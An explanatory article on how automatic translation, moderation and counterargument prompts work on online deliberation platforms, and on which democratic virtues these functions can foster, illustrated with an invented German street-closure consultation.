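# AI Translation, Moderation and Counterargument Prompts on Online Deliberation Platforms

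## Online deliberation platforms and the three AI functions

An online deliberation platform is a website or video room where citizens discuss a public question, usually before a public body decides it. In deliberation, people give reasons, listen to one another and weigh the question before making a decision or recommendation, or before someone else does. Cities use such platforms for street plans and budgets, ministries use them for draft laws, and researchers use them to find out what people think of an issue after discussing it. Many platforms also have other uses. Zisengwe and Stempeck list consultation, public planning and budget voting alongside deliberation in *What you should know about digital participation & AI*, and one city website may offer all of these.

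Organisers have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) to online deliberation platforms, and three of its functions act directly on what participants write and read. Automatic translation lets people who share no language understand one another. Moderation means deciding whether a contribution is acceptable and what happens to it if it is not. A counterargument prompt shows participants an argument against their own view, or asks them to consider one. Moderation differs from facilitation, which helps a discussion along, for example by inviting quiet people to speak, without judging whether contributions are acceptable. AI-written summaries and consensus statements serve a different purpose, which is to condense a group's views into one text.

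### What separates them from social media

People also argue about politics on social media, but the companies that run those networks make money from attention. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) describe how this leads feeds to favour posts that stir emotion and allows a small number of very active accounts to dominate. Designers of deliberation platforms can adopt rules that would reduce traffic on a social network. Some platforms limit how often one person may comment. Others ask users to engage with other people's views before posting their own, or display how opinion divides across the whole group so that users can see when a loud group is a minority.

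The boundary is not sharp, though, because a city consultation with an open comment thread that nobody manages can end up much like a newspaper's comment section.

### Written or live, open or by lot

Discussion can run in writing over days or weeks, or live by video. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, point out that this choice affects who takes part, because a live session requires everyone to be free at the same hour, while a written one requires people to keep coming back. The choice also determines how much time software has to act. It can hold a written comment until it has been checked or translated, but participants in a video session hear a remark before any program can assess it.

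Organisers also choose who can take part. Open participation admits anyone who registers, so it can attract very large numbers of people. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, received 1.9 million submissions through its online platform, according to *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter in a 2026 OECD report. Volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the population, and with that many submissions, few participants can read much of what others wrote.

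For a mini-public, organisers instead select a group of citizens, usually by lot, so that it resembles the population. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, which Enríquez and colleagues say typically has 50 to 200 members. Some are smaller. For a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30, who met over two weekends and produced 23 recommendations. Mini-publics can also be combined with open participation. Austria's Citizens' Climate Assembly of 2022 put its first draft recommendations online for discussion, and about 6,000 people took part.

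These choices affect what the AI is needed for. Moderation matters most in open participation, where strangers, spammers and organised campaigns can all post. In a mini-public, the organisers know who everyone is, and translation may matter more because a group that resembles the population will often include people who don't speak the majority language well.

### Four platforms

Austria's assembly ran its online round on Polis, an open-source tool on which people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. The software groups participants who voted alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. Polis has no reply button, so participants never argue with each other directly.

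Decidim is open-source software for proposals, debates and budget votes. It began in Barcelona, and communities around the world now run their own versions. New York City's version includes Google's automatic translation. adhocracy+, from the Berlin non-profit Liquid Democracy, is also open-source and mainly supports written participation. An organisation sets up a project and collects ideas, comments on a draft text or contributions to a debate.

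The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts discussions by live video. Gelauff and colleagues report that it had over 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025, and 54 deliberations with at least 100 people each. Participants meet in rooms of ideally 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator. Software manages the queue of speakers, keeps time, displays arguments that the organisers vetted beforehand, and privately nudges people who have said little. In the largest event, in December 2022, 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse.

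Some evidence suggests that discussion groups can work without a human moderator. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to an in-person meeting with a human moderator, an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. This is good news for organisers with small budgets, although similar shifts do not prove that the discussions were equally good.

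### The usual standards

Scholars mostly judge deliberation by four standards. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists them as rationality, civility, interactivity and equality, though many other scholars say "reciprocity" instead of "interactivity".

Rationality means that people give reasons for their opinions. "Close the street" is only an opinion, but adding "because children cross it on the way to school" gives others something to check and dispute. Civility means treating others with respect, including people one thinks are wrong. Reciprocity means that participants answer each other instead of posting separate monologues. Equality means that everyone has the same right, and a real chance, to take part and be heard.

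Online discussions often fall short of deliberative standards. *AI and Deliberation*, a literature review, cites studies in which many comments received no response and a few highly active users dominated. The standards are also disputed. Some theorists hold that personal stories and testimony should count as reasons, and critics add that demanding formal argument favours people with more schooling.

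Each AI function mainly supports one standard. Translation supports equality, moderation supports civility, and counterargument prompts support reciprocity. These standards can conflict. For example, a filter that keeps a discussion polite may remove a blunt comment from someone who rarely speaks up. Some designers also aim to foster what theorists call democratic virtues, which are lasting dispositions such as open-mindedness.

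### The path of one contribution

In an invented example, a German city asks on its platform whether to close a shopping street to cars. Leyla, who runs a bakery there, reads and writes Turkish more easily than German.

The city published its question and background papers in German, so the platform translates them into Turkish for her to read. She replies in Turkish that half her customers drive in from the villages and will stop coming.

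When she presses "send", a moderation program gives her text a toxicity score, an estimate of how likely it is to be abusive or to drive others away. The platform usually publishes low-scoring comments immediately and, according to Democracy Technologies' *The basic AI functionalities*, typically sends high-scoring ones to a human administrator. If the program cannot handle Turkish, the platform has to translate her comment first, and a clumsy translation can make a harmless sentence look rude.

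Leyla's visibility, meaning how likely other participants and the city's staff are to see her comment, depends on the order in which the platform shows comments as much as on the moderator's decision. If the platform sorts 300 comments by popularity and hers ranks 280th (both figures are invented), hardly anyone will scroll far enough to see it, even if it is published.

Jonas cycles to work and has already written in favour of the closure. Software can identify his position from his comment, a task known as stance detection. The platform then gives him a counterargument prompt by showing him Leyla's comment in German and asking whether he would like to answer it. Here the counterargument comes from another participant, but organisers could also write one or have an AI system generate it. Jonas's reply goes through the same moderation and reaches Leyla in Turkish.

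The planning department receives the discussion, perhaps as a list of comments but more likely as a summary, along with any errors made earlier. A comment that the moderators wrongly held back is missing, and a mistranslated one may count for the wrong side. The department then has to act on the result, and AI is of little help with that. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The chapter notes wide agreement in the literature that neither AI nor other digital tools can fix the weak link between participation and decisions.

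The three AI functions take different forms in a live video room. Everyone in a Stanford room uses the same language, so translation applies more to the agenda and briefing material than to the discussion. Moderation happens after people speak, when software flags harmful remarks. The nearest thing to a counterargument prompt is a private message suggesting a vetted argument that the group has hardly discussed. The suggestion depends on what the group has left out, not on what the recipient believes, so the argument may just as well support the recipient's view.

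### Classifiers and large language models

Platforms mostly use two kinds of software for these functions, classifiers and large language models (LLMs). A classifier sorts texts into categories. Its developers train it on many examples that people have labelled, say as abusive or acceptable, adjusting the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. It then gives each new comment a score, such as 0.83 for "abusive" (an invented value), and the organiser sets the threshold above which the platform acts. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, translate, classify and summarise. To moderate with an LLM, an organiser can describe a rule in plain words and ask whether a comment breaks it. This avoids collecting training examples, but the organiser still needs some labelled comments to find out how often the model is wrong.

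Behrendt and colleagues report that research is moving from classifiers trained for one task towards general models of this kind. Platforms have been slower to change. In *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1*, People Powered found that platforms were more likely to use older text analysis methods than LLM features, but expected that this could easily change.

### How common each function is

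The OECD chapter gives a rough count of AI tools for participation, covering 50 cases from 22 countries and dividing the tools into nine types. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief on the same cases by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports the number of cases for each type. Sense-making, the analysis of large volumes of contributions, is the most common, with 15 cases, followed by virtual assistants such as chatbots with 9 and translation with 8. Facilitation has 4 and moderation 3. Counterargument prompts are not a separate category, so the count has no figure for them.

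The figure for moderation is probably too low. The nine numbers add up to 50, which suggests that each case is counted under only one heading, although many tools do several jobs. For example, the OECD presents Go Vocal, a commercial participation platform, as a sense-making case because the city of Cambridge used it to analyse residents' comments on a design code. But Democracy Technologies lists Go Vocal among the platforms that screen for toxicity, and names toxicity screening, analysis of inputs and translation as the three most common AI functions in participation tools.

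The OECD collected the cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* through desk research and warns against generalising from them. Such a collection probably favours projects that people thought worth writing up over routine tools such as spam filters. Much of what the OECD found is also provisional. The report's summary describes most government adoption as ad hoc or in pilot projects.

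In *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere report a smaller survey that started from a list of 27 deliberation platforms. They assumed that every platform surveyed used AI in some form, but only 6 of the 12 that replied did. Three had built-in translation or other language support. Twelve replies are too few to show how common any of this is, but they do show that some deliberation platforms run without AI.

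### Where the research has gone

*AI and Deliberation* reviews publications in English or German on AI in online discussions. Searches in June and July 2022 found 407 candidates, and the review kept 171. It assigned each article to the standards it addressed, whether or not the text mentioned deliberation, so an article could count under more than one standard.

| Standard | Articles | Typical work |
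|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 115 | Finding arguments and topics, mapping debates, spotting duplicates |
| Civility | 34 | Detecting hate speech, sarcasm and cyberbullying |
| Reciprocity | 15 | Bots that encourage replies, selection of opposing arguments |
| Equality | 9 | Bots that invite participation, detection of passive participants |
| Other | 27 | Detecting social bots and misinformation, support for human moderators |

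There is therefore a sizeable body of research on moderation, but much less on counterargument prompts. One of the few examples in the review is D-BAS, a discussion system from 2018 that confronted participants with contrary arguments chosen by an algorithm. Translation is harder to judge from these numbers, because computer scientists have studied it intensively for other purposes, but there is little work on translation and equality within a discussion.

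The reviewers guess that difficulties with measurement explain much of the imbalance. A program can find an insult in a single comment, but it has to examine a whole discussion to tell whether people answer each other or a few participants dominate, and that is much harder to label and model. Equality also depends a good deal on whom organisers recruit, which no tool used during the discussion can make up for. The reviewers see promise in applications that present people with opposing opinions, but they leave open whether the shortage of such tools is an oversight or reflects what was technically and ethically feasible. Their search ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so it missed nearly all the work with LLMs, which can produce a translation or a counterargument on request.

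## Which democratic virtues the functions should serve

An organiser can judge a discussion by its rationality, civility, reciprocity and equality, and also by its effect on the people in it. Jonas might answer Leyla's comment politely and log off unchanged, or he might get used to looking for the best point on the other side and do the same at the next residents' meeting. An organiser who only needs a usable report for the planning department can ignore this difference, but one who also wants participants to form the habit has to design the AI functions to encourage it. Organisers should decide whether they want this before buying any software.

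### Epistemic and moral virtues

In *Nurturing Virtues with Digital Democratic Innovations* (2025), Mikhaylovskaya and Roumeas argue that online participation should do more to develop democratic virtues. They observe that researchers have worked hard to make digital tools deliberative, inclusive and representative but have paid little attention to how the tools could improve individual participants' character. They still want platforms to help make decisions, and treat virtue as a further benefit that designers have overlooked. In *Deliberative Virtues*, Barker (2013) had already found that theorists of deliberation largely ignored the virtues.

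Mikhaylovskaya and Roumeas distinguish epistemic virtues from moral ones. Broadly, epistemic virtues such as open-mindedness make people better at forming beliefs, and moral virtues such as empathy make them better at treating others well. Jonas could have either of these virtues without the other. Open-mindedness would lead him to take Leyla's claim about her customers seriously enough to change his mind if it holds up, and empathy would let him grasp what losing half her trade would mean to her.

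The political theorist Landemore (2018) names several traits related to open-mindedness: empathy, tolerance, curiosity, patience, charity in interpreting what others say, and humility about one's own views. She values them for the practical reason that a group can make better decisions when its members think differently, but only if they have the dispositions to use those differences. Mikhaylovskaya and Roumeas consider becoming a better citizen worthwhile in itself. An organiser can accept Landemore's reason without theirs, which matters when someone asks whether a city should concern itself with its residents' characters.

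Mikhaylovskaya and Roumeas propose practical ways to encourage both kinds of virtue. For open-mindedness, they suggest AI discussion prompts that challenge participants' views. For empathy, they suggest a separate section of the platform where people share personal stories. That section needs no AI, although AI translation would let more people read the stories.

Mikhaylovskaya's doctoral dissertation, *Strengthening Democracy with Digital Innovations* (2025), adds critical thinking and commitment to equality to the virtues, and acknowledges three difficulties with digital tools: algorithmic bias, privacy and unequal access. Each can hinder virtue. A storytelling section, for instance, invites people to publish details about their health or debts that they may later regret. Residents who never get online get no practice in these virtues through the platform.

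### What each function can train

Translation gives people more occasions to exercise all the democratic virtues, and with a wider range of people, but it doesn't train any particular virtue. For example, Jonas can't be open-minded about Leyla's argument if he can't read it, but even when it is translated, he can still scroll past it.

A counterargument prompt shows Jonas a reason against his view when he would otherwise have scrolled past, and asks him to engage with it. This gives him practice in considering opposing reasons, and if he does it often enough, he may begin to look for them unasked. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026), which also proposes five democratic principles for AI-supported deliberation, describes criticism as, in a way, the driving force of deliberation. But someone who always has to reply to an opposing argument could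 simply get faster at finding fault with it. Whether prompts train open-mindedness or skill in rebuttal probably depends a good deal on whether they ask "What would you answer?" or "What in this might be right?"

A prompt can also serve empathy if it describes a person's experience instead of an abstract argument. "Half my customers drive in from the villages" is partly an argument and partly a description of the speaker's experience.

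Moderation enforces decent language by holding back comments that break the rules. This gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't necessarily make them respect the person they are writing to. Moderation comes closer to training when the platform tells writers which sentence broke which rule and lets them rephrase it, because they then have to work out how the remark would sound to someone else. It also removes a barrier for other people, since insults can drive their targets out of the discussion, and people who leave can't practise any democratic virtues there.

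### Seven deliberative muscles

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, has a more detailed scheme. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes seven capacities, which it calls "muscles" because they grow with use and weaken without it. For each capacity, it lists some uses of AI that would strengthen it and others that would replace it.

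| Muscle | What it involves | AI use that could strengthen it | AI use that could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examining one's own values and beliefs | Questions that help people state their values and notice tensions | A chatbot that infers a person's position from demographic data |
| Reasoning | Weighing evidence and expertise | Turning dense briefing papers into podcasts or videos | Weighing competing views on people's behalf |
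| Dialogue | Listening, responding, taking turns, giving reasons | Live translation and captions | Drafting a participant's contribution |
| Vulnerability | Sharing feelings, tolerating conflict, feeling the weight of others' experiences | Pointing out a strong objection that the group has passed over | Softening harsh language before it reaches the reader |
| Collaboration | Moving from individual reasoning to shared judgement | First-draft summaries for the group to revise | A finished summary presented as what the group said |
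| Imagination | Picturing alternatives concretely enough to discuss them | Finding precedents and similar projects | Asking a model what the future could look like |
| Facilitation | Guiding a small group fairly and productively | Private hints to inexperienced facilitators | Software that decides who speaks and for how long |

The muscles overlap, and DemocracyNext doesn't regard the list as complete. They also differ from virtues in that a muscle is mainly a capacity, while a virtue includes the willingness to use it well. A practised debater may listen closely to find a weakness in an opponent's argument, which takes a strong dialogue muscle but no open-mindedness.

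DemocracyNext's full paper, *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, uses a test from a 2016 work by David Krakauer to tell whether a tool strengthens a human capacity or replaces it. The test is whether the capacity persists once the tool is taken away. Krakauer calls the abacus a complementary artefact because people who trained on one can still do arithmetic without it. If the capacity has declined, the tool was competitive. A tool can also compete with one skill and open up another, as when a calculator weakens mental arithmetic but frees people for harder mathematics.

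The paper cites one experiment that comes close to a removal test. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who had used AI for as little as ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once it was taken away. This is a warning about relying on AI for reasoning, but solving a problem alone is very different from arguing with a neighbour about parking. Nobody has run a removal test on most deliberation tools. DemocracyNext acknowledges that it has to rely on argument to predict a tool's likely effect, so its table is best read as a set of well-informed guesses.

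Prompts do fairly well by these guesses, as long as the participant does the thinking. DemocracyNext's example is Cartographer, an app from the developer Plural Reality that Japanese organisers have used at several stages of a deliberation. After an expert has spoken and answered questions, each member first works alone with the app to sort out what they think and what they don't yet understand. The group then looks at everyone's results on a large screen before the conversation begins. This also lets the group see what quieter members think before the confident ones start talking.

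The paper warns, however, that an over-scripted tool can steer everyone towards the same few positions and leave them believing they reached those positions on their own. Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, calls this "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). A counterargument prompt runs the same risk if it shows the same two or three objections every time.

Some online forums use AI to soften harsh language before the recipient sees it, which serves democratic virtues poorly. DemocracyNext allows that this might prevent escalation in a volatile forum, but objects to it in a deliberative setting, where people are supposed to learn to cope with friction. The objection to rewriting is sound, but it is weaker against holding back threats and slurs, because receiving them makes few people better citizens. A platform that wants people to learn to cope with friction would therefore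 remove abuse, leave anger alone, and never change anyone's words without asking.

### Does automatic translation cost the participant anything?

DemocracyNext sorts automation into three classes by how much it weakens participants' capacities. Automating facilitation, or the group's effort to make sense of its own discussion, defeats the purpose of deliberation. Automating a first-draft summary causes a real loss, but the added speed or reach may justify it. Automating translation, transcription, captioning or scheduling causes almost no loss, because participants would not have grown by doing that work.

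This is largely right for Leyla and Jonas. Neither would have learned the other's language during a three-week consultation (the length is invented), so without translation they would not have talked. DemocracyNext describes a real case in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where a citizens' assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. The members still had to discuss and revise its contents.

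Krakauer's test, though, only works once the organiser has said which capacity it applies to. If the platform switches translation off, Leyla and Jonas can't understand each other, just as before. Their capacity to talk across languages has neither declined nor grown, however many debates they have had. But each may have become more willing to listen to people like the other.

In some groups, translation does replace work that people could have learned from. Suppose a mini-public includes several members who speak the majority language haltingly. Without software, the others have to slow down, drop the jargon, and ask "did you mean this?", while a bilingual member may step in to help. They practise patience and charitable interpretation, two of the dispositions on Landemore's list. Automatic translation removes the need for this effort. Most organisers should still switch it on, because working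 without it is hardest mainly for the people who struggle with the language, and many of them would say less or stay away. Organisers can restore some of the lost practice by encouraging participants to ask each other what they meant.

It also matters whether translation is spoken or written. DemocracyNext supports translation partly because it lets people hear another person's reasons with the tone of voice intact. Written translation loses that tone, and it may also weaken anger or hesitation that the original words conveyed. Aoyama argues that any system that works through language shapes thought to some degree. A translation can therefore change what participants think the other person said, even if it doesn't affect their abilities.

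Finally, a city may lose its capacity to provide interpreting, which its residents could never do for themselves. If it stops hiring interpreters because software is cheaper, it depends on the software's supplier. DemocracyNext raises this risk for deliberation in general, noting that a practice built on an AI tool would stop if model prices jumped or a political dispute cut off access.

### Should public bodies try to improve citizens' characters?

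A government that tries to make its citizens more open-minded treats them as pupils, and many people will object that its job is to listen to them. The government may also have a stake in the outcome. The German city that asks residents about closing a street has probably already drawn up plans, and its staff could easily start to think of residents who accept the plans as the open-minded ones.

The worry is more pressing now that systems that adapt to the individual have spread from commerce into public governance, as Wessel Reijers describes in *Technology and Civic Virtue* (2023). Reijers's list of technologies that affect civic virtue includes online reputation systems and social credit, in which authorities reward or penalise people according to records of their conduct. A platform that tracked how often Jonas engaged with opposing views and displayed a score beside his name would be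 a small step towards such systems.

It also matters who picks the virtues. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers objects that unelected people make the value choices in democratic AI tools. She mainly criticizes software that steers groups towards consensus, but a developer who decides that every user needs more empathy makes the same kind of choice.

One reply is that every platform shapes its users' habits. Sorting comments by popularity rewards people for pleasing the crowd, and an open thread without rules rewards persistence. An organiser who doesn't think about virtue will still train users in some habits, most likely those the software's default settings encourage. This is a good reason to think about habits, but it doesn't entitle a city to promote any habit it likes.

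A more useful reply is that a city can ask participants to consider an opposing argument because the task requires it, which is Landemore's practical reason, without aiming to reform them. Courts expect jurors to hear both sides before they reach a verdict, and few people see that as an attempt to reform the jurors. Mikhaylovskaya and Roumeas seem to have moved slightly towards this more limited aim. In the abstract of an earlier conference version, they hoped that participants would become better citizens "and, arguably, better people", while the abstract of the published article mentions only better citizens.

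The objection succeeds against secret training, against scoring individuals, and against prompts that challenge only the opponents of the city's plan. It has much less force against a platform that tells everyone what its prompts are for, challenges all sides equally and lets people switch the prompts off. Enríquez and colleagues also list agency and autonomy among their guiding principles for AI in deliberation. The opt-out is important because, if the platform is the main place to comment on the plan for the street, a shopkeeper who dislikes being prompted can't just go elsewhere. Even an open and balanced prompt may persuade or manipulate people, which is a separate problem.

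### Does prompted behaviour count as virtue?

The other objection comes from virtue ethics itself. *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* describes Aristotle's view that virtue depends on how someone acts as well as on what they do, such as whether they act voluntarily and deliberately. If Jonas considers Leyla's argument because a box on the screen won't close until he does, he has complied with the software, but he may not be acting out of open-mindedness.

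But Aristotle also answers this objection, because he thought that habit perfects the virtues. People usually begin a good habit at someone else's prompting. Children say "thank you" on instruction for years before they mean it, and we don't usually think the instruction was pointless. On this view, a prompted act is practice for virtue, and the prompt works if people need it less over time.

For this reply to hold, a platform has to prompt people often enough to form a habit, and a three-week consultation that shows each person two prompts offers hardly any repetition. The prompting also has to fade. DemocracyNext makes this point about facilitators, the best of whom gradually withdraw as the group learns to run its own conversation. A platform could prompt in every debate at first, then occasionally, then only at a participant's request. Participants also need some freedom to refuse, since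 otherwise the act never becomes voluntary. A dismissible prompt will produce fewer replies than a compulsory one, but those replies are better evidence of open-mindedness.

A harder version of the objection is the "situationist challenge" in the article's title, the claim from social psychology that circumstances explain people's behaviour much better than stable character traits do. If that is right, Jonas may be fair-minded on a well-designed platform and unfair on a bad one, without a lasting disposition to be either. Organisers could accept this, because good conditions would still produce a better discussion and perhaps a better decision. But the city would have to keep providing those conditions, and it should stop claiming that it makes better citizens.

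### What evidence of lasting virtue would require

DemocracyNext is optimistic about deliberation in general. It cites research in which members of citizens' assemblies became more tolerant of other political views, trusted fellow citizens more and talked more about politics with family and colleagues afterwards. Backström, Grönlund and colleagues are more cautious in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, calling the evidence on civic virtues "somewhat mixed" and contrasting it with the robust changes found in participants' opinions. None of these findings isolates the effect of an AI function.

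Some of the confusion comes from the word "virtue". In *Deliberation and civic virtue*, Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2010) used it for political knowledge, trust, a sense of being able to influence politics, and readiness for political action. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues (2025) examined the same four in a citizens' panel on the city centre of Turku, Finland. These matter for democracy, but someone can be knowledgeable, trusting and politically active and still have a closed mind. Backström and colleagues come nearer to empathy by including perspective-taking, the ability to see a question as another person sees it.

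Their data come from the Finnish trial of discussion with and without human moderators, in which 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel prices over a weekend and answered surveys before and after. Random assignment makes this a strong design for comparing the three settings. It is less suited to showing lasting virtue, because everyone deliberated, so there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't. Surveys around a single event also can't show how habits change. *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* rejects one-off measurements for this reason and calls for studies that follow people's habits over time.

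In a hypothetical test of counterargument prompts, with invented numbers, the German city randomly divides 600 residents into two halves and shows prompts to only one half during three debates. Six months later, it holds a fourth debate on a new subject without prompts. Coders who don't know which half each resident was in count the comments that deal seriously with an opposing argument. Among residents who never saw prompts, 20% of comments do so.

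If the share is 30% among those who saw the prompts, the practice had a lasting effect. If it is 12%, they had come to rely on the prompts, and the tool replaced a capacity. If it is also 20%, the prompts affected behaviour only while they were there, if at all. In this last case, the tool would pass Krakauer's test as DemocracyNext states it, because the capacity persists, even though nobody has gained anything. DemocracyNext's broader question, whether people are more capable at the end than at the start, is therefore the better one for organisers.

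The city would also have to track who drops out. If prompts annoy stubborn people into leaving, the remaining users will look more open-minded even though no individual has changed. The researchers should therefore try to reach everyone they originally assigned, including those who quit, perhaps with a short task outside the platform.

Counting comments still doesn't reveal why people wrote them. Jonas, for example, may have learned that balanced comments get more attention. *Measuring cyber wisdom* developed a questionnaire on how wisely school pupils behave online, which addressed motive by asking about their ideal digital world and their moral reasons for using the internet as they do. These questions help, but pupils who have just taken a course on online virtue can guess the desired answers, as can adults who have just spent a weekend deliberating. Interviews and observation in ordinary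 settings, such as a residents' meeting that the city doesn't run, would be harder to game.

Moderation and translation need separate tests. For moderation, researchers could check whether people stay civil in a later discussion with a lighter filter. For translation, they could check whether participants later seek out or answer people from another language group, since participants aren't expected to have learned the language. Chwalisz and colleagues want the field to develop such measures through long-term studies that combine surveys, interviews and observation. Such studies are expensive for a single city, but cities that use the same software could share the cost and follow their participants together.

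## Translating contributions between languages

Leyla and Jonas can only argue about the shopping street if each gets a faithful translation of what the other wrote. A comment goes through several steps before the other person reads it, and the organiser has to make a choice at each one.

### From the writer's language to the reader's

The software first detects a comment's language. This is easy with a paragraph but hard with "Super!", which could be German, English or French, or with a comment that mixes two languages. The language setting in a user's account is unreliable because bilingual people switch languages. Barriere, Jacquet and Hemamou (2022), in *CoFE*, found comments in Catalan and Esperanto on a platform built for the 24 official languages of the European Union (EU). A detector limited to those 24 would probably label Catalan as Spanish, leading to a bad translation. The safest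 approach is to show the writer the detected language beside the "send" button, where one click can correct it.

The software can then translate Turkish straight into German or go through a third language, usually English, which translators call a pivot. Using one pivot for 24 languages reduces the number of translation directions from 552 (24 × 23) to 46, half into the pivot and half out of it. The European Parliament's interpreters have used pivots since 2004, according to *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe to Consider a Multilingual...* (2025), a study by a researcher who sat in on one of the EU's multilingual citizens' panels.

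Translating through a pivot language gives each comment two chances to pick up an error. If each step introduced a serious error into 3% of comments (an invented figure), and the errors were independent, about 6% of comments would end up with at least one. Information can also be lost when the pivot language has no way to mark it. Turkish and German both distinguish a polite "you" from a familiar one, but English doesn't. If Leyla addresses Jonas with the polite *siz*, it becomes "you" in English and may then become the familiar *du* in German, which some readers find rude from a stranger. Direct translation avoids this, but it isn't always better, since a system may have been trained on far more Turkish–English and English–German text than Turkish–German, so organisers who can choose should test both routes.

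A glossary fixes the translation of terms that have a precise meaning in the debate. German street signs, for example, often allow *Anlieger* to enter a street closed to other traffic, which includes residents, their visitors and people visiting businesses there. Translating the word into Turkish as "residents" would wrongly suggest to Leyla that her customers have to stay out. The software must also be able to adapt glossary terms, because Turkish adds endings to nouns and an unchanged phrase can make the sentence ungrammatical.

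The glossary should preserve participants' wording. If one person writes "driving ban" and another writes "traffic calming", each term is part of its writer's argument, and replacing both with the city's official term would be taking sides. Before the debate opens, the city should ask people from each language group, including some who oppose its plan, to check the glossary.

The platform should keep the original comment as the official record and note which system produced each translation, and when. Staff can then check disputed sentences, and the platform can translate the comment again when a better system comes out. Every translation should start from the original. The observer of the EU panel saw a proposal's meaning change after it was translated twice. An interpreter put a French-speaking member's proposal into Romanian for the group's facilitator, who typed it into a spreadsheet.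 Google Translate then turned the entry back into French for the group, and *égalité* (equality) had become *émancipation*. The interpreter, the facilitator or the software could have caused the change, and the spreadsheet didn't include the member's original words to compare.

Readers also need to know that they are reading a translation, whether or not the law requires a label. Many EU websites use eTranslation, the European Commission's system, and display a standard notice. The version on the website of Italy's Department for European Affairs says that the translation gives only "a basic idea of the content" and that no human was involved. A notice from the European Commission also links to the original page. On a deliberation platform, each comment should have its own label, such as "Translated automatically from Turkish", with a button that shows the original.

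Labels can bias readers against translated comments. Leyla sees a label on nearly every comment, so she soon stops noticing it. Jonas sees one only on the few comments by people who don't write in German, and he may come to treat those comments as less reliable or their writers as outsiders. Small, neutral labels probably reduce this effect, but leaving out the labels would be worse, because Jonas would blame Leyla for the software's mistakes.

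Finally, authors should be able to correct translations of their own comments. Leyla reads some German, so she might notice that the software has turned "half my customers" into "half my income". Authors who don't know the other language can check a back-translation, in which software translates the result back into their own language. This catches gross errors, but it can also hide a mistake or add a new one. Bilingual readers are a better safeguard if the platform gives them a way to report errors. The platform should also keep earlier versions of a translation, since Jonas may already have answered the faulty one.

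### Translating by default or on request

A platform can translate every comment into the reader's language automatically or wait until the reader asks. An option between these is to detect the reader's preferred language and offer a translation, as the page *Climate risk and the Norwegian economy* does on the EU climate website Climate-ADAPT.

Translating comments only on request keeps the original in view and saves computing costs. It also suits people who read several languages and prefer the writer's own words. But every extra click loses readers, and it affects language groups unevenly. In a debate with, say, 290 German comments and ten Turkish ones, someone who reads only Turkish has to click to follow the debate at all, while someone who reads only German can read the 290 German comments and never open the Turkish ones. Translation by default is therefore fairer to the smaller group.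 Bilingual users can tell the platform which languages they read, and it can leave comments in those languages untranslated.

The European Commission offers *eTranslation* free of charge to public administrations, so a public body in the EU doesn't have to buy a commercial system to translate contributions. Eligible organisations can connect their own software to the service. All data stay within the Commission, which is an advantage when residents' comments reveal their political opinions. The city would still have to check that the service covers the languages its residents use.

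### Written comments and live speech

Written comments leave time to correct translation mistakes. The author can check the translation, and a puzzled reader can go back to the original. In a video meeting, the software has to turn speech into text, translate it, and then display subtitles or read the translation aloud. A misheard word is carried into the translation, and the conversation has moved on before anyone can correct it.

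Word order makes live translation harder still. German and Turkish often put the verb at the end of the sentence, so a system translating into English has to wait for it or guess. Waiting makes the subtitles lag, and guessing sometimes makes them change while people are reading them. Human interpreters face the same difficulty, but they also condense what they hear. *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues, 2024) describes interpreters as passing on the necessary parts in an understandable form, whereas speech translation systems only "translate all words uttered", including the false starts.

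Speakers can make their speech easier for both humans and machines to translate. The European Parliament's interpreting service asks them to use their native language, speak at a moderate pace, avoid acronyms, and not read aloud from a text. These rules are also reasonable for a video deliberation, although they favour people who are used to speaking in public.

Some projects combine speech and text. EUCOMMEET (2026), an EU-funded research project, describes a 2023 experiment in which participants had two 90-minute video meetings and a 50-minute plenary over nine days, and also wrote in a forum that was open for six of those days. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, around 400 people took part in all the project's activities, and the European plenaries brought together citizens of at least three countries using a translation tool. Isernia, whose team ran the trials,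 regarded it as a key success that the system was robust and could support open dialogue, but the team was still analysing how the technology affected the quality of the discussion.

Humans and software can also share the work. At the citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, where members deliberated in seven languages, a tool called Dembrane transcribed the conversation at each table and could translate the transcripts and summaries for the other tables. Interpreters still handled live speech, because a person in the room catches things that no tool will, according to DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly*. This division of labour makes sense for a small assembly on an important subject, but an open written consultation with thousands of comments can rarely afford it.

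### One discussion in 24 languages

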